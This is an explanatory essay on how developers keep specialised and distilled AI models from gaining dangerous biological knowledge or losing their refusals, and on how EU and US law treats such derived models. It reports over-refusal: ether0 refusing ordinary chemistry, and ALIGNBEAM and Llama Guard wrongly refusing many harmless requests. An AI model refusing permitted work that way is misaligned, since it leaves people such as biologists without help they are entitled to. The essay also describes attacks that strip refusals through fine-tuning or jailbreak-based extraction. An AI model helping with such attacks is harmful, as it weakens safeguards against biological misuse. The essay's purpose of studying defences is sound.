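A developer can make a specialised model safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it, or by making sure it still refuses dangerous requests. These aims need different methods. A model learns a precise scientific fact from the few documents that contain it, so removing those documents can remove the fact, but a general willingness to help doesn't come from a small set of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why filtering works for biological knowledge, while earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate.

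### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two steps. Software first checks every training document against a list of terms common in writing about biological threats, and keeps the documents with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the total. A small classifier then reads the rest and discards those that seem too close to the subject. Because it had so few documents to read, the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and its stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the listed terms.

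The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, so the team also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge or common sense.

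The ignorance also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Harmless training on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. The Wikipedia result probably matters more to a company that plans to specialise its model, because the company will be training it on harmless text.

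O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is few in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training text, since even the relatively harmless WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. They also tried teaching the models false biology, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no defence in the study worked when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

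Developers of biological models also filter their training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, left out viruses that can infect human cells, and the model became worse at predictions about human viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that a similar filter for the open version of the protein model ESM3 removed viral sequences and "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that later training can restore some of the capability that such filters exclude.

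A company can apply the same kind of filter to a transfer set, but this is less effective than it seems. If the student began as a general chat model, it learned its virology in pretraining, and leaving virology out of the teacher's answers won't remove that knowledge. Filtering by subject also misses general habits, such as the preference for deletion that Dang and colleagues' student models picked up from plans that never mentioned it.

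### Suppressing a capability before distillation

Few developers want to pretrain a model again to remove a dangerous capability. Unlearning, which is further training to suppress the capability, is cheaper, but a little more training afterwards usually brings the capability back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, investigated why, using Korean as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained both the bilingual model and a new model with random starting weights to reproduce the English model's probabilities. Both came to behave almost exactly like the English model, even on Korean text. But when the researchers taught them Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the new one took about as long as the English model.

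The likely explanation is that the bilingual model never lost its Korean. To imitate the English model, it only had to stop Korean from affecting its outputs, and a small change to the weights can do that. The weights that had made it good at Korean were mostly still there, so a small change in the other direction could restore its Korean. The new model had no such weights, and nothing in the English model's outputs trained it to develop them. A student that starts from random weights learns from its teacher's outputs, so it may lack an ability that the teacher has but doesn't show in those outputs.

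Distillation can serve as a safety tool if the teacher lacks the dangerous capability. Developers have no ready-made model that lacks only the dangerous knowledge, so Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted capability in the teacher and then distilled the teacher into a new student. One method was to train the teacher to spread its probabilities evenly over all possible tokens when given unwanted material. A teacher's probabilities can reveal something the training data leave out, as in Hinton's experiment with the missing digit, but a student can learn little from them if they are flat.

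Students made this way relearned the missing skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. But the result depends on how well the teacher unlearned. In a test where models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, one method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

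Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing power. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues started from a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

The student is identical to the teacher, including its hidden knowledge, when α is 0, and starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. Higher values of α made the missing skill harder to recover but required more distillation to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the student was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

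The method was less impressive when Lee and colleagues applied it to a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, to remove knowledge that WMDP tests. The model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between robustness and lost skill. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation, because they used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original pretraining. They may be right, but confirming it would require a full-scale run.

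In specialised fields, a company that wants a small model, for biology say, will usually start from an existing chat model, because teaching a new one to read and write is expensive. That chat model already has whatever dangerous knowledge it picked up in pretraining, so ordinary distillation doesn't have this safety benefit. A student trained from scratch still has to learn when to refuse.

### Adding refusals to specialist training

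The simplest way to keep refusals is to include them in the training data. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) compared models specialised in eight professional fields, trained with and without safety examples. The models were specialised using LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that are trained and added to an existing model. Without safety examples, harmful requests got harmful answers 69.8% of the time on average across seven models. With them, the rate was 1.4%.

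Adding the safety examples reduced useful skill only slightly, with accuracy on knowledge questions in each field falling by an average of 2.8 percentage points. However, Arazzi and colleagues started from models with no refusal training, so their figures measure how much the examples taught, not how many existing refusals specialisation would have removed. The low rate of unsafe responses also depends partly on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, one automated judge still counted 19.1% of responses as unsafe, while the other two counted about 1%.

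A developer that specialises its own model has little excuse for not mixing safety examples into the training data. The main risk is overdoing it, as FutureHouse did when ether0 learned to refuse ordinary chemistry. But a hospital that downloads a finished medical adapter can't mix in safety examples, because it doesn't have the original medical data and usually lacks a good set of safety examples. Refusals learned this way may also be lost if a customer trains the model again.

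### Refusals that survive the next round of training

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make refusals last longer by copying them from a teacher model, SafeLM-1.7B, that had learned them during pretraining. SafeLM's developers had rewritten moderately unsafe web pages as safer text and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. The model is hard to corrupt but not very capable, so few people would want to use it directly.

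Shang and colleagues instead used it to teach an ordinary model of the same size, through on-policy distillation on prompts from the teacher's safety data. To protect the student's other skills, they gave ordinary instruction data 30% of the weight in the training objective. They then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics, as a customer might, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after the fine-tuning.

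| Model | Attack success before maths training | After maths training | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student trained on SafeLM's written answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Student of SafeLM, on-policy | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

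All four students looked safe before the mathematics training, so testing them only then would have shown little difference. Afterwards, the student that had learned on-policy from SafeLM gave harmful answers about a third as often as the others, and it had lost no general skill. This suggests that both the teacher and the method matter. The student trained only on SafeLM's written answers was no more robust than one with ordinary safety training.

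The advantage was smaller for larger students from a different family. After the mathematics training, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 11.9% of the time with the new method and 16.7% with ordinary safety training. The advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful, so the method protects against careless customers much better than malicious ones. The method could be tested with only one teacher because few developers have released models with safety built into pretraining.

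Shang and colleagues used the same method to pass a teacher's lack of knowledge on to a student. The teacher was one of the filtered models from "Deep Ignorance", and the student was Zephyr-7B-beta, an existing model with ordinary knowledge of biology. After distillation, the student scored 31.3% on a version of WMDP-Bio, and mathematics training raised this only to 32.0%. A copy of Zephyr that had undergone ordinary unlearning started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3% after mathematics training. The distilled student lost more general skill, averaging 51.4% against the unlearned copy's 56.9%.

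This result may be consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that an existing model keeps hidden knowledge even when it learns to imitate one that lacks it. Lee's group tried to bring the knowledge back by teaching the missing subject, while Shang's group taught mathematics. Zephyr may well have kept its biology in a form that unrelated training doesn't disturb. Its developer could feel fairly safe about a customer fine-tuning it on arithmetic, but much less so about one fine-tuning it on virology, which a life-sciences company's customers are more likely to do.

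A developer without a safer teacher can sometimes make one from the model itself. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal values on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find the pattern associated with refusing. Adding this pattern to the internal values produced a temporary teacher that refused everything. The researchers identified the 50 tokens whose probability rose most consistently, then used on-policy distillation on just 100 harmful requests. They directly corrected the student's probabilities for only those 50 tokens, which should limit the damage to other skills.

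SafeSteer cut harmful responses from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no loss in general ability. The reductions were small in the two Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% in one and from 3.8% to 3.5% in the other. All four models in the main tests were general-purpose models that already refused most harmful requests. A specialised model might be harder to fix, because the method depends on a clear internal pattern for refusing. Gan and colleagues argue that specialist training can degrade that pattern, so they prefer to take it from another model.

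### Repairing a finished model

Someone who downloads a specialised model that refuses too little may still be able to repair it without any training data. Arazzi and colleagues trained a program called NeWTral to convert the weights of an unsafe adapter into what they might have been if its developer had included safety examples in the training data. They made pairs of adapters that differed only in whether they were trained on such examples, and the program learned to predict the safe version from the unsafe one.

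The researchers found that the corrections for adapters in different fields had almost nothing in common. Their average cosine similarity was 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The correction that makes a medical adapter safe is therefore of little use for a legal one, so the simpler approach of applying one correction to every adapter is unlikely to work.

NeWTral combines two converters. The more aggressive one makes the adapter much safer but removes a lot of its expertise, lowering accuracy by 23 points on average and by 43 for one model. The gentler one preserves the expertise but leaves more harmful answers. A third network sets how much of each to use for each block of weights. The combination cut average attack success from about 70% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The 13% rate is still about nine times the rate for adapters that had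 safety examples from the start.

Chemistry was one of the harder fields because its specialist knowledge is often itself dangerous. The refusal rate in chemistry was 40% with the gentler converter and 77% with the combination. In medicine, the rate rose from 76% to 96%.

NeWTral repaired 12 of the 14 adapters that the researchers downloaded from a public site. It also worked reasonably well in fields missing from its training, where the share of answers that one judge rated unsafe was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher. But each base model needs a separately trained version, and Arazzi and colleagues do not claim that NeWTral can stop a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it. They also tested it only on base models without instruction training, while many specialised models start from chat models.

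### Adding a safer model at the start of each answer

A developer can also leave the specialist's weights unchanged and have a safer model help it write. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) based their method, ALIGNBEAM, on the finding that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. The specialist and a small general model that is good at refusing each compute probabilities for the next token, and the program averages them. Because the two models may divide text into tokens differently, the program converts the safer model's choices into text and then into the specialist's tokens before averaging. It averages probabilities for only the first six tokens, or the first 20 for a mathematics model that tended to begin a refusal and then help anyway. The specialist then finishes three versions of the answer alone, and another small model picks the least harmful.

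| Specialist | Refused plain harmful requests | Refused disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40.2% → 91.7% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance | 29.6% → 94.8% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| Mathematics | 11.2% → 80.6% | 11.5% → 15.0% |

The method worked very well on plain requests from the AdvBench test but hardly at all on the longer, disguised ones from WildJailbreak. The finance model refused fewer of the disguised requests than before. The method can only add caution that the safer model already has, and that model may also have failed to identify the disguised requests as harmful.

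ALIGNBEAM also makes models refuse more harmless requests. For a general Llama model in the study, wrongful refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on one test and from 11.0% to 22.3% on another. Llama Guard, an ordinary blocking classifier, caught more of the harmful requests but wrongly refused about 34.5% of the harmless ones on that second test. A biologist would probably find either system frustrating. Generating three versions of each answer takes about five times as much computing as generating one ordinary answer, though a setting that uses a single version roughly halves this.

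Chawla and colleagues report that specialist skill fell by only 0.4 points in both medicine and mathematics. The mathematics result is convincing, since the model still got 76.6% right. The medical model scored 13.1% before the change, so it had very little skill to lose. The researchers also ran both skill tests with a setting that needs less compute, while the refusal rates in the table come from the full version.

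Letting the general model influence the whole answer can make the specialist much less accurate. Gan and colleagues tested a method that does this, and in one pairing accuracy on school mathematics fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. Most of the wrong outputs contained the right answer, but the general model had made the specialist keep writing after it should have stopped, and the marking program took a later number as the answer. ALIGNBEAM should mostly avoid this because the specialist writes the ending alone. Gan and colleagues' own method, CREST, avoids it by adjusting the specialist's internal values instead of its token probabilities.

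Like blocking classifiers, methods of this kind don't protect a specialist model whose weights people can download, but the effect of filtering data before pretraining is present in every copy.

### What a vaccine researcher needs

The more dangerous knowledge a developer removes from a model, the less useful the model may be to some of the scientists it is meant for. A vaccine researcher has to know how a virus enters cells and how it might change to escape immunity, and much of that knowledge is dual-use. Evo 2's weaker predictions about human viruses may protect the public, but they also make the model less useful for designing vaccines against those viruses.

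O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering didn't reduce their models' general skills. They tested the models' knowledge of ordinary biology with high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. That was a sensible way to test whether the filter was precise, but it didn't measure the loss that would matter most to a virologist.

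Refusals are easier to adapt to the user, as GPT-Rosalind-6 shows, but they are also easier to remove. For a model whose weights will be public, filtering is the better protection, and some loss of virology capability seems acceptable. For a hosted model, the argument for keeping the knowledge and controlling who can use it is stronger. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the web server for AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, doesn't allow predictions for certain viral proteins, which is a small example of restricting a hosted model.

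O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for hosted models, in which a developer could filter the model and then let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing information. This relies on the weakness they found, that a filtered model can still use what it reads. It might work well for looking up facts, but the questions in their test were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract in front of them. Working out why an experiment failed requires connecting many facts that no single document contains, and a model that never learned virology may be bad at that even with a good database.

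Separate models may therefore serve biologists better than one filtered model. A company could give vetted laboratories the full model and everyone else a version without the most dangerous knowledge. It might not have to pretrain twice, because it could keep the full model and use a suppressed copy to teach a new public student, as Lee and colleagues propose. The public student would be safer to distribute because it would have little hidden virology knowledge to recover. The full model would still need refusals, careful vetting of users and strong protection against theft, but far fewer people would have access to it.

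## How the law treats derived models

Most of the protections described so far are voluntary. A law could require a developer to retest a specialised model, depending on whether the model counts as new and who made it. The scope of the three most relevant laws depends mainly on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Status | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | General-purpose models above about 10²³ operations, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ |
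| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model in New York |

### A developer's own versions in the EU

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which includes large-scale harm to public health. Its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

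Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main pretraining run. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), concludes that specialisation by the original provider never creates a new model. On that reading, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is legally the same model as GPT-5.5, and GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same as GPT-6 Astra.

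OpenAI therefore wouldn't have to notify the Commission about each version separately, but its duty to assess systemic risk would cover them all. The Commission expects more thorough checks before key decisions about a model. Releasing a version that refuses fewer requests ought to count as a key decision, although the Commission doesn't give that example.

The law is less clear about a distilled student with its own pretraining run. The Commission mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly. But its rules for counting compute allow for a teacher and student that are different models, so a provider could argue that the two are one model or two.

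### The one-third rule for outside companies

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

If the original model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵. A drug company that specialises the model with 10²³ operations uses 0.2% of the original amount and would need about 167 times as many operations to reach the threshold.

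The guidelines include an approximation for large language models that shows what this means in practice:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the test is whether a company trains the model on a third as much data as was used to train the original. An original with 500 billion parameters would have trained on about 17 trillion tokens, and a company would have to train it on another 5.6 trillion to become its provider. The drug company's 10²³ operations correspond to about 33 billion tokens, which is still over a hundred times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore their filtered models' knowledge of biology.

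A company that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Above the threshold, the company must document only its own changes. If the original poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

Below the one-third line, only the original provider has duties under these rules. The Commission chose that line partly because a provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should consider smaller modifications, including a biology specialisation, in its own assessment. But a developer that has released its model's weights may be unable to prevent a dangerous version even if it foresees one.

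In hosted fine-tuning, the developer keeps the weights. The Commission says that control of the weights may help determine who made the modification, so the developer could be responsible for a version that a customer trained through its service.

### Counting a distilled student

If a student counts as a separate model, it has its own compute total. Suppose a company distils the 500-billion-parameter model above into an existing 8-billion-parameter chat model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 10 billion tokens of biology answers, and the company discards half. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one.

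| Step | Operations | Counts towards the 10²⁵ line? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Training the small chat model originally | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Writing the answers | 1 × 10²² | Yes, including the discarded half, if the answers are private |
| Training the student on the remaining answers | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | Yes |

The total compute counted for the student model is about 7.3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, or 7% of the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, even though the student's new skills come from that training. Including it would bring the total to five times the threshold.

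The company might not count as the student model's provider. If another firm made the small chat model, the company has only modified it, and the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Training on the answers used a thousandth of that. Even if the compute used to generate the answers also counted, the total would be about 4% of the threshold.

Specialisation can also take a model outside these rules, because they apply only to models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's examples of excluded models include ones that can only transcribe speech or play chess, even if they took 10²⁴ operations to train. A tool that only designs proteins would almost certainly be excluded, and FutureHouse's ether0 might be too, because it lost the ability to hold a conversation.

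According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a general model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, so strong refusals or vetted access wouldn't exempt a dangerous biology model. If the model's weights are public, though, people may have downloaded it before the Commission acts.

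### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code requires independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip this evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This exception could matter for derived models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a related exception to the requirement to publish summaries of safety reports.

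Comparable benchmark scores are part of the evidence that a derived model is "similarly safe". Scores that measure only skill wouldn't show whether the derived model has stopped refusing requests that the original refused, so a developer relying on the exception should compare refusals too. A company that doesn't follow the Code may have to give the Commission's AI Office more information, including details of modifications made during a model's life.

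The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. Those discussions could settle some of the questions about student models, but outsiders may not learn the answers.

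### California and New York

SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather than a one-third test. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

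California's test can produce a different answer from the EU's. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and another company then gave it 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The addition is 22% of the original, so the company wouldn't normally become the model's provider in the EU. In California, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. A specialised version of any model already above 10²⁶ is also a frontier model there, however little training the specialisation took.

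It is harder to say who is legally responsible for a derived model. New York's amended law, which follows California's approach, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A start-up that fine-tuned a very large open model could arguably meet that definition, but it would avoid the heaviest duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates.

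A separately trained student can fall outside the definition of a frontier model much more easily. California's total counts the operations used to train and modify the student, but not those used to train its teacher. The biology student in the example used less than 1% of the compute needed to count as a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, originally defined frontier models to include those made by knowledge distillation from another frontier model, if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in compute. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

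New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed the distillation clause and the cost thresholds for frontier models, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* concludes that the final law doesn't cover distilled models. This is true of most of them, but a distilled model whose own training exceeded 10²⁶ operations should still qualify as an ordinary frontier model.

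The deleted clause would have done little about cheap specialist models. At $10 per chip-hour, its $5 million threshold equals 500,000 chip-hours, while the Qwen3 Technical Report lists about 1,800 for on-policy distillation in mathematics. A student that was good only at biology might also have failed the clause's requirement for similar capabilities. The deletion probably matters most for large commercial students, which many more people would use.

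### Unauthorised distillation

Federal policy has focused on unauthorised copying. On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to government departments and agencies. The memorandum's main claim, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*, is that foreign entities, mainly in China, are using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that this also lets them "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

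Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government promised to promote information sharing between American developers, help them detect copying and work with them to hold those responsible to account. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the policy still needs specific accountability mechanisms. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a day before the memorandum would go further by creating a public list of entities responsible for such copying and authorising sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

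The measures in the memorandum don't address a company that distils its own model and fails to rebuild the refusals. Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models, which is a good reason not to restrict the technique itself. But the memorandum's measures would not require an authorised developer to test what its student model refuses.

According to Sokhansanj, American law usually does not treat a student model as stolen property, even if it was distilled without permission. Copyright gives an AI company little claim over text that no human wrote, and distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. A trade-secret claim is also difficult, because an ordinary customer could see the same answers. That claim might be stronger if the copier had obtained hidden reasoning or the probabilities of individual tokens.

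Breaking the terms of use isn't normally a computer crime either. Sokhansanj thinks the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more promising when someone a developer has blocked gets back in with false accounts or credentials. Prosecutors could then punish the deception, but that alone wouldn't make the student model safer or remove copies people had already downloaded.

### Compute as a measure of danger

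Compute measures how much training a model received, regardless of subject, so an extra 10²³ operations count the same whether the model was trained on tax law or virology. Very small amounts of training can also matter, since 100 harmless examples may be enough to damage a model's refusals. One pass through 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. For the small chat model in the table, that is a hundred-millionth of the EU's one-third threshold.

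The state legislature recognised part of this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which says that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. A model's ability to give such help does not necessarily depend on its size.

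There are still good reasons to use thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Regulators can therefore learn about a large model before anyone can test it. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* also argued against unduly burdening businesses that make small modifications. Most specialised models are harmless, and a hospital that adapts a model to summarise patient notes shouldn't need a biological risk assessment.

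Test scores also have problems as legal triggers, because they can depend on how often a model refuses to answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 outscored GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's biorisk-knowledge test only because it refused less. A law with a limit between their scores would have covered only GPT-Rosalind-6, and a developer could have stayed below the limit by testing a version that refused more questions. Compute is the same for both models and doesn't depend on refusals.

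The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may change its approach, possibly by using benchmarks as well. Regulators could keep compute as the test for original models, but require checks of biological capability and refusals for any derived version trained substantially on biology. That would cover the student in the table without affecting the hospital. Regulators would have to define "substantially", and someone would have to check what was in the training data.
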